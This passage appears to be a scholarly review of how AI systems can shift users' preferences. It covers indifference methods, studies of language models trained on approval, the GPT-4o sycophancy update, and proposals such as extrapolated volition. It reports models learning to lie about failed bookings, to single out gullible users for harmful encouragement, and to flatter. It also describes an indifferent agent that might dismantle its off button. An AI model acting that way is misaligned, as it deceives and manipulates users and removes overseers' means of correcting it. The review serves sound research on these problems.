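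An agent that follows this rule can still have a reason to avoid asking what it should make. Suppose it can make either three of one thing or one of the other, and will find out which before it acts. If it expects a reliable person to tell it that the right thing is whichever is harder to make, it will avoid asking, because asking reduces its expected score from 1.5 to 1. Its average probability for cake is 0.5 whether or not it asks, so it hasn't broken the rule. Armstrong therefore requires the rule to hold given any fact, such as the fact that cake is easier. He says it isn't clear how to build an agent that satisfies this requirement, which may be too strong to be useful.

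He then proposes a more direct method, which compensates the agent when its values change. Suppose it is maximising *u* and receives a signal to maximise *v* instead. The signal passes through a random device that has a tiny chance of blocking it for good. If the signal gets through, the agent's new score is

After a machine's preferences change from *u* to *v*, its score is *v*, minus the *v* it expects now that the change has gone through, plus the *u* it would have expected if the device had blocked the change.

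In Alice's case, *u* could be her preference for healthy food and *v* a preference for fast food. Suppose the assistant expects to score 40 if it goes on serving *u* and 90 if it switches to *v*. Without compensation, it gains 50 by getting her to change her mind. With compensation, its score after the switch is *v* − 90 + 40, which it expects to be 40, so it gains nothing. If fast food were hard to get and the assistant expected only 10 from *v*, its score after the switch would be *v* − 10 + 40. It would again expect 40, so it would have no reason to stop her changing her mind. The two added terms are constant after the switch, so the assistant then acts as if it were scored by *v* alone.

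Armstrong proves that if the utility such an agent can produce is bounded, it acts as a pure *u*-maximiser before the change and a pure *v*-maximiser after it. In effect, it always acts as if its present values will last. *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) later addressed the general problem of making an agent behave differently after some event, and distinguished events the agent can rig from events it can't.

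This indifference has several costs:

- The agent will sacrifice anything it is going to value later for the smallest gain now. If Alice is about to switch to *v*, it will destroy something worth 1,000 by *v* to gain 0.01 by *u*. Armstrong regards this as something indifference requires, though perhaps undesirable.
- It has no reason to protect the mechanism that updates its values. In an earlier version of the idea, which made an agent indifferent to its off button, the agent might dismantle the button for raw materials.
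- It may build other agents to help it and leave the updating mechanism out of them.
- It doesn't want to learn Alice's new preferences, and merely doesn't mind learning them. Designers can add a wish to learn, but this upsets the balance, and they then have to estimate the effect.

The design also leaves much of the influence in place. Carroll and colleagues analyze a system that replans at every step using the person's current preferences, much as Armstrong's agent does. It leaves natural Bob alone. But if something else turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, the system adopts his new preferences and shows him conspiracy theories because he now gives them 100. This locks him in just as firmly as if the system had aimed to keep him that way. It encourages Derek to write until he hates writing, and then stops. Removing the system's motive for changing people is therefore not enough, because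 people can change even when the system has no motive to change them.

### Choosing which influence to allow

More recently, Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, question whether removing influence is the right aim. They argue that AI systems inevitably affect how people form preferences, and that even asking people what they want helps to form the answer. They propose treating alignment as a control problem, in which designers regulate how a system affects the development of preferences instead of scoring it by how well it satisfies them. Under this proposal, preferences should develop coherently, on good evidence and with the person's reflective endorsement, while manipulation stays within bounds and the person remains empowered.

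They also divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, long-term commitments to being a certain kind of person, and abstract values. This describes Alice more usefully, because her request for fast food may be a short-term want that conflicts with a lasting commitment. But the division doesn't show that the commitment should take priority, so Watson's question to Frankfurt remains. An assistant that could change her commitments would also have a reason to change those first.

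Some of Kanwal and Tran's conditions separate Bob from Diana better than the eight objectives do. The requirement of good evidence, for example, rules out conspiracy theories but not exercise. The conditions of coherence and reflective endorsement need more care, because a locked-in person has very coherent preferences, and Bob, once converted, may endorse his views after as much reflection as he can manage. The proposal is right that a designer has to judge kinds of influence rather than rely on a total, but that judgment then depends mostly on what counts as "manipulation" and "reflective endorsement", and people disagree about both.

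Carroll and colleagues suggest a different extension, in which people's reward functions can evaluate changes in their own state of mind. In the present model, Bob can object to being converted only by giving a low reward to the action that converts him. With the extension, Alice could give a reward of −500 to losing interest in her health because an assistant soothed her, and 0 to losing it because her doctor gave her new evidence. This would put meta-preferences directly into the objective and could distinguish between two routes to the same state of mind.

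It would still leave open whether to use Alice's evaluation of the change from before or after it happens. Once soothed, Alice may rate the soothing at 50. Under the real-time objective, her earlier rating of −500 counts once, at the step where she changes, while her later satisfaction counts at every step after that. Over a long enough horizon, that satisfaction will outweigh the −500, as with Bob's −10,000.

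## Evidence that stated preferences shift and that training can exploit this

Bob and Alice are invented, so their cases can't show how much real preferences shift, or whether real training exploits this. Three different claims are also easy to confuse. Suppose a woman says on Monday that patient A should get a kidney, and on Thursday that patient B should. She may have misread the screen, so her answer changed but her preference didn't. She may have changed her mind. Or a system may have changed her mind because it scores better if she favours B.

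To show that preferences change, researchers have to find that people's answers to the same question differ more when given weeks apart than when given minutes apart, because answers vary even within a few minutes. To show that a system gains by changing preferences, they have to find that the same behaviour scores higher with people whose preferences the system has changed than with people whose preferences it hasn't. High ratings alone aren't enough, because the system may only be giving people what they wanted all along.

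### Who should get the kidney

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Each patient was described by eight features, including child dependents, years of life gained, past violent crimes and time on the waiting list. Participants could do up to five sessions, about two days apart, with 60 pairs in each. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the order of patients and features shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. The results cover the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed the attention checks and finished at least three sessions.

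On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair of patients 6% to 20% of the time. They changed it less often when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient than when the features split evenly. They changed it more often when their choices drew on many features, and when they took longer to answer.

Rates like these could arise without anyone changing their mind, since someone with a fixed preference who slips one time in ten will depart from her usual answer 10% of the time. The timing of the departures can help distinguish slips from changes of mind. Suppose two people each choose patient A in eight out of ten showings. One person's two exceptions are scattered, which looks like slips, while the other's both come in the final session, which looks like a change of mind. The study's stability measure doesn't capture this difference, because it gives both people 0.8.

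Keswani and colleagues therefore also looked at the rule behind each person's choices. They fitted a simple statistical model to the 60 answers from each session, then checked how often the models from two sessions agreed on 10,000 random pairs, correcting for chance. Agreement fell as the gap between sessions grew, which wouldn't happen if people simply made slips at a constant rate. But the correlation was only −0.12, so the few days between sessions explain very little of the disagreement.

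They then divided people at the median on both measures:

| Answers to repeated pairs | Rule from session to session | People | How the rule developed |
|---|---|---|---|
| steady | steady | 147 | relied increasingly on the feature that mattered most |
| steady | shifting | 49 | the same, from a more complicated start |
| unsteady | steady | 55 | used many features throughout |
| unsteady | shifting | 153 | used many features and kept changing their importance |

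This sorts people by pattern but, as Keswani and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't separate real change from noise. The people who simplified their rules may have worked out what they cared about, or they may have been tired. Those in the last row may have been rethinking the problem or answering carelessly (they answered faster than the people in the row above). The researchers conclude that distinguishing these explanations requires people's reasons as well as their choices. But the reasons people give can be unreliable too. Among those who finished all five sessions, the people with the steadiest answers tended to describe more features as important than their choices reflected.

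The instability also affected AI models trained on the answers. With one kind of neural network, trained separately for each person, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people in the last row than for people in the first. With GPT-2, an old language model that the researchers trained on everyone's answers together, the difference was 5 points, but GPT-2 predicted every group worse. Part of the difference is unavoidable because no model can predict a random slip. The networks' errors for people in the last row are more telling, because they increased with the age of the training data. This was clear for three of the four sessions that the researchers used for training, although growing fatigue could have the same effect.

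The study covers a week or two of hypothetical decisions by people with no medical role, and most who signed up didn't finish three sessions. No AI talked to the participants, so any changes the study found are ones people make without a system pushing them.

### Training a model on approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when there is a system that can push. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model whose makers had already trained it to behave safely. It talked to simulated users, played by other language models, who gave each conversation a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Training made the approved answers more likely, and the cycle repeated until approval stopped rising. There were four settings:

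- In therapy conversations, users wanted support for something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approved if they got it. The model came to encourage them.
- In political conversations, it came to agree with even the most extreme views.
- In a booking service, the booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see this. The model came to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to raise doubts about whether the user should travel at all.
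- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model came to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.

In the first two settings, the model flattered users who already wanted encouragement or agreement. The advice setting is much closer to a system that gains by changing what people want, because the users began undecided and their later approval depended on what they decided. However, the researchers built that dependence into the simulation, and they call the setup unrealistic. The result shows that training can exploit an incentive to influence users when one exists, but not that real users create one.

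A second experiment depends less on how realistic the average user is. In the therapy setting, the researchers made only 2% of users approve of harmful encouragement, and gave those users traits such as being gullible. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and to behave properly with everyone else. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxicity. So even if nearly everyone gives sensible feedback, a system may learn to exploit the few who don't.

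The attempted fixes had mixed results. Mixing in safety data did little, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations worked better. In the booking service, the model stopped lying about bookings, but it more often talked users out of making them. The filter had blocked the false report, but the model could still avoid a bad rating by changing the user's mind.

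Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters. They also tried rewarding the model over as many as ten steps of conversation, but training became too unstable to produce much more harm than with one or two. They therefore did not really test the prediction that influence earns more reward over long horizons. All the users were simulated, because training a manipulative chatbot on real people would have been costly and ethically doubtful.

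### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that added real users' approval to the model's training. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

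The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company had no test specifically for sycophancy before release. Its other automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update.

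In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time, a statement Willison quotes in his own *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. OpenAI also said that a single default personality can't suit the preferences of 500 million weekly users. That is surely true, but a poor fit with users' immediate preferences doesn't explain what went wrong, because the users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it.

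OpenAI gave no figures, described its assessment as preliminary, and had changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs-up reward contributed. The episode is good evidence that a preference-satisfaction target based on immediate approval can favour behaviour that its designers reject. It isn't evidence that anyone's preferences changed, because people may have liked agreement just as much beforehand.

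### What flattery does to the person giving the rating

Other researchers have measured judgements and ratings together. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first tested 11 models on requests for advice and descriptions of bad behaviour. The models endorsed what the user had done, or planned to do, 49% more often than people did. On posts from a Reddit forum where other members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. (The models date from 2025 or earlier.)

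They then ran three experiments. In two of them, people imagined being in one of the Reddit conflicts and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, people discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o for eight rounds. According to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), they instructed GPT-4o to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" in one condition and as the opposite in the other.

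| Effect of the flattering version | Imagined conflict, replies in a warm or neutral tone (804 people) | Imagined conflict, reply said to come from a person or an AI (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |

People also rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. In the two experiments that varied tone or used live chat, they were 13% more likely to say they would use the model again. They often called the flattering model "objective" or "fair". When they believed an AI had written the reply, they trusted it less but were influenced just as much.

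Willingness to apologise is a preference about what to do, or close to one, so a single conversation seems able to shift preferences, at least briefly. It is harder to judge how much of the difference came from flattery making people less willing to apologise, because the comparison model condemned the user, which may have made people more willing. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval.

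The experiments also can't show that the shift caused the higher ratings. The same conversation changed people's minds and pleased them, and they might have rated it just as highly if it had pleased them without changing their minds. A system trained on those ratings would learn to flatter in either case, but it would be rewarded for changing people's minds only if the shift itself raised the ratings.

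*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compares an ordinary assistant with an objective one, a mildly sycophantic one and a strongly sycophantic one. On five-point scales, people gave the objective assistant 3.66 for respect and the strongly sycophantic one 4.47. But the ordinary assistant averaged highest for satisfaction (4.41, against 3.76 for the objective one) and trust (4.26, against 3.73). This suggests that people lower their ratings for objectivity more reliably than they raise them for extra flattery. People changed their numerical opinions in about 37% of the discussions, but that figure alone doesn't show which assistant influenced them, or how many would have given a different number anyway.

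### Three weeks with a flattering assistant

A shift in preferences that lasts for weeks matters more for a long-running system than one that lasts an hour. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 people in the United States to a flattering assistant, a neutral one, a challenging one or no assistant. Those with an assistant discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks.

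People usually preferred to take such matters to friends and family. Those with the flattering assistant had a weaker preference for this than those with the neutral one, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), though they spent no less time with other people. Slips are an unlikely explanation because people were assigned at random, so those with the neutral assistant should have made just as many. This is therefore better evidence of changed preferences than the kidney study, although the effects are small and three weeks is still short.

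One result comes close to showing that a system can gain from the change. The flattering assistant's ratings for making people feel understood rose over the three weeks, and faster than the neutral assistant's. Neither assistant remembered earlier conversations, so the same instructions received higher ratings from people who had used the assistant for longer. However, these people may just have become better at explaining themselves, and no other rating of the conversations rose. The researchers also told the assistant to flatter, rather than training it on these ratings.

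What people choose can also differ from what they say they want. In a separate study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 228 people rated the support they wanted when seeking advice and valued emotional support much more from someone close to them than from an AI. But another 500 people tried all three assistants, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one, often because it seemed to understand them best. These were different people answering different questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. Still, a designer who learned from the choices would build an assistant that doesn't match the stated preferences.

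### Approval outside the laboratory

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for ones that could distort someone's beliefs, take over their value judgements or lead them to act against their values. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The most common severe problem, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk of these harms received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

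Some users regretted sending messages that the chatbot had written for them, saying things like "it wasn't me". This regret can come after they have rated the draft. If someone gives a draft a thumbs-up in the evening and is ashamed of the message by morning, only the thumbs-up goes into the training data.

These data are observational and mostly show how a conversation could affect someone, not how it did. People who leave ratings may differ from those who don't, and the data include no ratings of more careful answers to the same requests. Sharma and colleagues also suggest that the approval could reflect a real desire to defer. A user who wants someone else to make her decisions has a preference about how much her own judgement should count, but a user whose judgement the chatbot has distorted could give the same thumbs-up.

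### What a direct test would look like

None of these experiments tests preferences about future preferences or preferences that refer to themselves. Participants answered questions about kidney patients, quarrels, advice and the assistants, but not about how much their later wishes should count or whether an assistant should try to stop them from changing their minds.

A test of preferences about future preferences would have to begin before the assistant has any influence. Researchers could ask people who want help with their diet what the assistant should do if they have lost interest in healthy eating three months later, and whether it matters why they lost interest. They would ask again after two days to measure how much the answers vary, then randomly assign people to an assistant that keeps learning from their ratings or one that never changes, and ask once more after three months.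 Suppose 10% of answers differ after two days, 16% after three months with the fixed assistant, and 35% after three months with the learning one. If the random variation in answers stays the same, roughly 10 points are noise, 6 are change that would have happened without the learning, and 19 are due to the learning.

To test whether changing its users raises the learning assistant's score, both groups could rate the same set of its answers. If its own users rate the answers 4.5 on average and the other group rates them 4.1, then 0.4 points of its score come from having changed the people who rate it.

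Self-referential preferences need a different method. Researchers could ask people how much weight, from 0 to 100, an assistant should give to their views about how it weighs their wishes, supposing that it now gives those views a weight of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100. Wherever the answer equals the supposed weight, there is a fixed point. Three people might answer like this:

| Supposed weight | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 | Fixed points found |
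|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers like Petra's | 100 | 75 | 50 | 25 | 0 | 50 |
| Answers that reinforce themselves | 0 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 0, 50 and 100 |
| Answers with a sudden drop | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

The second person's preferences leave the weight ungrounded. The third person's may be contradictory, but their answers could also change steeply between 25 and 50, with a fixed point somewhere in that range, so the researchers would have to ask about the weights in between. They would also have to repeat every question on another day. When asked which patient should get a kidney, people changed their answers up to a fifth of the time. This question is much stranger, so some people would probably make up a preference on the spot.

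## Whether a different target removes the problem

A designer could use questions like these to learn how unsettled someone's preferences are, but not to settle them. Several researchers have therefore proposed giving systems a different target. In the oldest proposal, the system still aims to satisfy preferences, but only idealised ones.

### What people would want if they knew more

According to full-information accounts, what is good for someone is what they would want if they knew all the relevant facts. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked without helping him.

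Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, wanted a superintelligent AI to apply this idea to humanity as a whole. It would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up together. It would act where these predictions converge and people's wishes agree. But he adds that the wishes should be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated, interpreted as we wish that interpreted", so the definition depends on people's preferences about how to apply it.

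He adds this because people can have desires that they don't want to count. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. The procedure checks whether Fred wants a desire to count before it checks what his desires favour, so it excludes his wish to kill Steve, however strong that wish is. This gives Fred's higher-order preference the authority that Frankfurt claimed for such preferences and Watson questioned.

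The proposal also responds to contradictions by giving muddled wishes less influence. Yudkowsky uses "muddle" for cases where someone wouldn't want a banana if they got one, but would complain if they didn't. Bykvist's bachelor, who would regret either marrying or staying single, is muddled in this sense. If the predictions become too chaotic, a newly built AI should leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess. This doesn't tell the bachelor whether to marry, but it is safer than an answer that depends on an accident of how the AI was coded.

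Yudkowsky revised parts of the plan within days of writing it, and the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* says he considered it obsolete almost immediately. The main problems the wiki lists are that the plan would be extremely hard to carry out and that human values may not converge. Researchers continue to discuss the idea behind the plan, but in 2024 Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still found it far from clear how to put such an abstract principle into practice.

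### Who chooses the conditions

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) argue in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that the usual conditions for idealising preferences, such as calm and full information, are themselves meta-preferences. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives, and the paper cites evidence that emotional decisions can be more consistent than unemotional ones. Such a person may not regard calm as an improvement. So we need her meta-preferences to work out her idealised preferences, but these are among the things we wanted to idealise.

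Whether this circle is vicious depends on what the person thinks in each state. Suppose Otto is deciding whether to leave his job and join a band. When he is calm, he wants to stay, with strength 6. When he is excited after a concert, he wants to leave, with strength 9. In each state, we ask him which state we should trust.

| When calm, Otto trusts | When excited, Otto trusts | States that endorse themselves | Verdict |
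|---|---|---|---|
| calm | calm | calm | stay |
| excitement | excitement | excitement | leave |
| calm | excitement | both | ungrounded |
| excitement | calm | neither | contradiction |

The circularity causes no problem in the top two rows, because Otto gives the same answer in both states. In the other two rows, idealising his preferences fails in the same ways as Mira's deference to her earlier and later selves.

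Letting trust come in degrees removes the contradiction, as it did for Sam's desire to be badly off. Suppose calm Otto would give his calm preferences a share *a* of the weight, and excited Otto would give them a share *b*. If those preferences actually have a share *p*, the combined answer is *ap* + *b*(1 − *p*), which must equal *p*. With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.3, we get *p* = 0.3 + 0.6*p*, so *p* = 0.75. Staying then scores 0.75 × 6 = 4.5 and leaving scores 0.25 × 9 = 2.25. The last row of the table, where *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, also has a solution at *p* = 0.5, where leaving scores 4.5 and staying scores 3. Only the third row remains ungrounded, because *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 reduce the equation to *p* = *p*, and any share is consistent.

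However, this method rewards certainty. If calm Otto gives calm 99% of the weight and excited Otto gives it none, calm's final weight *p* must satisfy *p* = 0.99*p*, so it is zero. Excitement gets all the weight because only calm Otto admitted any doubt. A system that idealised Bob's preferences this way would side with the conspiracy theorist if natural Bob were slightly more open-minded.

Otto may also object to averaging. Yudkowsky noticed a similar difficulty with his own rules for balancing people's wishes. He wrote that compromise is itself a rule about rules, and that it is almost impossible to remove if people have to compromise on how to remove it. He concluded that a strong enough majority might need to be able to rewrite the starting procedure entirely.

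### Replies to the circularity objection

Yudkowsky replies that we can ask the questions in order. He grants that it makes no sense to ask what definition of the made-up word "flongy" you would choose if you were flongier. But we can ask what definition of wisdom you would choose if you knew more and thought faster. We can then ask what definition you would choose if you were wiser in that sense, and continue until the answer stops changing.

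This avoids circularity at the start, because giving someone more facts doesn't require a definition of wisdom. But the final answers may depend on the starting point, and Yudkowsky accepts that the programmers choose it. He isn't very worried about this, so long as every possible outcome would be good to live in. That seems reasonable for finding an acceptable future for humanity. It helps Otto less, because he could have a decent life in either career and wants to know which to choose.

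Defenders can also say that some of the conditions don't depend on meta-preferences. Fred already wants the diamond, so correcting his belief about the boxes helps him get what he wants, whatever he thinks about information in general. This is persuasive for facts about how to get what one wants, but less so for facts that change what one wants, because, as Bykvist argued, people may respond differently to the same facts once different lives have changed their characters.

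For a similar reason, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept informed preferences as a partial solution. When a person's preferences change because she is discovering what she likes, a system can aim at what she will eventually discover. But well-informed preferences can also drift, or change because someone deliberately takes up a new way of life, and the later preferences are then no better informed than the earlier ones.

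Finally, a defender could say that calm reflection is a better guide to what is good for Otto whether or not he agrees. This breaks the circle, and it may satisfy a philosopher looking for a theory of welfare. But it gives up some of the appeal of preference theories, because it means overruling Otto if he distrusts calm. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) make a broader version of this point. They argue that deciding what counts as "full information" takes judgements about human flourishing that preferences can't supply.

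Franklin and colleagues think any ethics of preference change has to weigh meta-preferences against first-order ones. They don't conclude that idealisation is hopeless, but weighing the two brings back the difficulties Armstrong's method ran into.

Idealising people's preferences may not remove the AI's incentive to influence them either. Yudkowsky's AI would predict what people will regret, but its actions would help determine those regrets. He was still looking for an order of calculation that would avoid an infinite regress. On a mailing list in 2004, he explained that humanity's collective volition is the function that determines what the AI's code should be, rather than something outside the AI that it tries to satisfy. If so, there is no separate judge for the AI to manipulate, but also none to notice a mistake.

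He therefore considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But a good future might horrify the judge. Many people in the America of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, and even most abolitionists would have been disgusted by interracial marriage. A veto protects people if the procedure goes wrong, but it also lets one person's present values override everyone's later ones.

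### The standards of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should aim to meet the standards for its particular job, instead of aiming to satisfy preferences. A general-purpose assistant, for example, should meet the standards of a good assistant. People's preferences would still be evidence about what those standards are. They argue that much of today's training already works this way, because people who compare a chatbot's answers usually judge whether the answers are helpful, harmless or truthful, and don't report what they want for themselves.

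For narrow jobs, this removes most of the failures. A program that fills in Sam's tax return does well if the return is correct, whether or not he wants to be badly off, and it gains nothing by changing what he wants. (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept ordinary preference targets for limited tasks such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost.)

It is harder to say what a general-purpose assistant should do. On their account, a good assistant admits it is uncertain about what someone values, and doesn't pretend to know which option is best when the choice is hard. It recognises that a person's values can matter more than her immediate requests. It lets those values change through exploration, reflection, choice or even drift, but doesn't manipulate them.

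This gives sensible advice about the philosopher choosing between Oxford and Sweden. The assistant can describe both lives and leave the choice to her, so nobody has to compare her two possible selves on a common scale. But Alice's assistant has to either order the fast food or refuse. It should presumably refuse if she still values her health and order if her values have changed in an acceptable way, so the answer depends on which ways of changing are acceptable.

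Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected by a system to negotiate its standards. Where that isn't practical, the system could follow standards they *would* agree to. This brings idealisation back, because what people would agree to depends on how informed, calm and patient we imagine them to be.

Actual agreement has a different weakness, because the system can affect it. Suppose 60% of people vote against letting assistants soothe users out of worrying about their health. After a year of using such assistants, only 30% do. If designers follow the latest vote, the assistants will have influenced the standard they are held to. If designers keep to the original vote, they may be enforcing a view that people have abandoned for good reasons.

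Alice's problem has therefore returned in a milder form. An assistant that follows a rule has no score that it could raise by changing people's votes, unless its makers also reward it for being popular. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue plausibly that people will find it easier to agree on norms than on a ranking of every possible outcome. But a general-purpose assistant will often meet cases that the negotiated norms don't cover.

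### Recording why people value things

Carroll and colleagues showed that no objective that uses only numbers can distinguish Bob's conversion from Diana's exercise. Edelman and colleagues attribute the problem to preferences themselves, because a preference ranks one thing above another without including the reason. Someone who puts her career before her friends may be ambitious or under pressure, and her choices look the same either way.

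One proposal is to use "thick models of value", structured descriptions of what people care about, including why they care about it and how different values are related. These models would restrict what can count as a value, much as a grammar restricts what can count as a sentence, without specifying which values people should have.

Some of these models include tests for whether a change in values is an improvement. A new value might correct an error or omission in an old one, or it might explain when each of two conflicting values should take priority. For example, respect for the person you are talking to might explain when to be honest and when to be tactful. Alice's change of mind passes the first test if it comes from her doctor telling her that her diet is making her worse, but not if it comes from the assistant soothing her worries.

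The tests work less well when both sides have reasonable criticisms. Nagel's young man can say his older self has forgotten the value of risk and strong emotion, and the older man can say the younger one overlooked security. If Paul gives up art for banking, the change may not correct any error.

Edelman and colleagues' main example of a thick model in use is moral graph elicitation, a method developed by Klingefjord and colleagues, who asked people how ChatGPT should respond in difficult cases, such as when a Christian girl is considering an abortion. A language model interviewed each participant to find out what they would pay attention to when choosing a response. Some who began by saying that ChatGPT should quote the Bible against abortion came to emphasise giving the girl opportunities to talk to mentors she trusted. Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by following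 one value instead of another in that situation, and the researchers combined these judgements into a graph, which they used to identify the winning values. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value hadn't won.

This is encouraging evidence that people who disagree can accept a common procedure, but not that the winning values are better. The procedure also relies on participants' own views about what makes someone wiser. Those views could be circular, like the tenant's comparisons of flats, and whoever writes the algorithm would then have to decide how to break the circle.

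The interviewer could also influence the result. Edelman and colleagues warn that when people describe their values in long conversations with an AI, it is hard to separate what they would have said anyway from suggestions they merely accepted. The warning is about methods based on unstructured text, but it seems to apply to interviews by a language model too. Edelman and colleagues also describe thick models as still mostly theoretical.

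### Limits on how a system may change people

Kanwal and Tran accept that systems will change what people want, and try to limit how they do so. Their system estimates a person's well-being and tries to improve it, but may use only policies that meet five constraints. They call these constraints meta-preferences, a term they take from Franklin and colleagues, who use it for a person's preferences about their own preferences. But a designer could impose Kanwal and Tran's constraints on someone who doesn't share them.

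The constraints depend on each other. Reflective endorsement, for example, is judged only at the end, when Bob may already be a contented conspiracy theorist. Protecting him therefore takes a separate constraint, that the factual errors behind his preferences not be expected to grow. This would also stop an assistant from soothing Alice by making her underestimate the risks to her health, but it wouldn't stop one that left her beliefs alone and made her care less.

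Another constraint limits how far the system may move someone's preferences from where they would be under some baseline policy. It measures this distance at every step, adds up the results and sets a budget for the total, so it can forbid a small, lasting change while allowing a large, brief one. Suppose an assistant makes someone fonder of vegetables by 1 point on a 100-point scale, and the change lasts for a year. At one measurement a day, this uses 365 points of the budget. If it instead moves someone by 50 points for five days and then lets them recover, it uses only 250. A budget of 300 would forbid the smaller change and allow the larger one. Kanwal and Tran also cap the distance at any single step. A cap below 50 would prevent the larger change, but the budget would still forbid the smaller one.

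The choice of baseline also matters. Suppose a pupil's interest in maths would grow by 5 points if everyone left her alone, and by 30 with a human tutor. An AI tutor that raises it by 30 has moved it 25 points from the first baseline and 0 from the second. Kanwal and Tran suggest that a human tutor may be the right comparison in education, but they leave the baseline and the limits open in general. They acknowledge that the target is underdetermined until someone decides which changes count as improvements.

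They criticise ParetoUD, which gives every reachable self a veto, for favouring inaction. But their own proposal would allow more action than ParetoUD does only if its limits were loose enough, and they give no rule for setting those limits.

It matters who sets the limit on the assistant's influence. If Alice sets it, the assistant may be able to soothe her into raising it. If the company sets it, soothing Alice makes no difference, but the company may earn more from a looser limit. An outside body could do better if it revised the limit on a fixed schedule and the assistant couldn't gain from its decisions. The body might still choose badly, or respond too slowly when Alice has good reasons to change. But those are familiar problems with making rules, and they don't lead to a contradiction or reward the assistant for changing her.

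### Written principles

AI companies already write down some of their judgements about good behaviour. Anthropic introduced "constitutional AI", in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles and is then trained on the revisions. OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec. Edelman and colleagues classify both as "values-as-text", meaning that they state values in ordinary language without a fixed account of what a value is or how values fit together.

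Their example is a conflict between an immediate request and a long-term interest. A student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, and the system has instructions to be helpful to users. Giving the answers would help the student pass, while refusing would help the student learn. Explaining the ideas without giving the answers might do some of both. Edelman and colleagues argue that the instruction doesn't favour any of these responses, so the system relies instead on patterns in its training data. Adding another instruction can have unexpected effects, as when telling a system to be safe as well as helpful might lead it to refuse to give any medical advice.

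This seems right about short principles, but longer ones can do better. A document could require an assistant to hold a user to a commitment she asked it to enforce, unless she gives a new reason for dropping it. That would settle Alice's request for fast food, since she gave no reason. The rule wouldn't require her preferences to be consistent or the assistant to measure how strong they are. But the assistant would still have to judge what counts as a reason, and Alice could invent one. Edelman and colleagues note that law handles similar problems with precedents and procedures for interpretation, which a developer could presumably add.

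A written rule also stays the same when Alice changes her mind, unlike a score learned from users. This protects her from an assistant that could raise its score by changing her mind. But the company decides how much her long-term interests count against what she asks for, and she may disagree with the company about what those interests are and how much they should count.

### Asking again, keeping options open and settling for enough

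A system can avoid some of these problems by attempting less. If an assistant isn't sure what Alice wants, it can ask her, but the way it asks may affect her answer. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although the numbers were equivalent. The assistant could ask both ways and act only if the answers agree.

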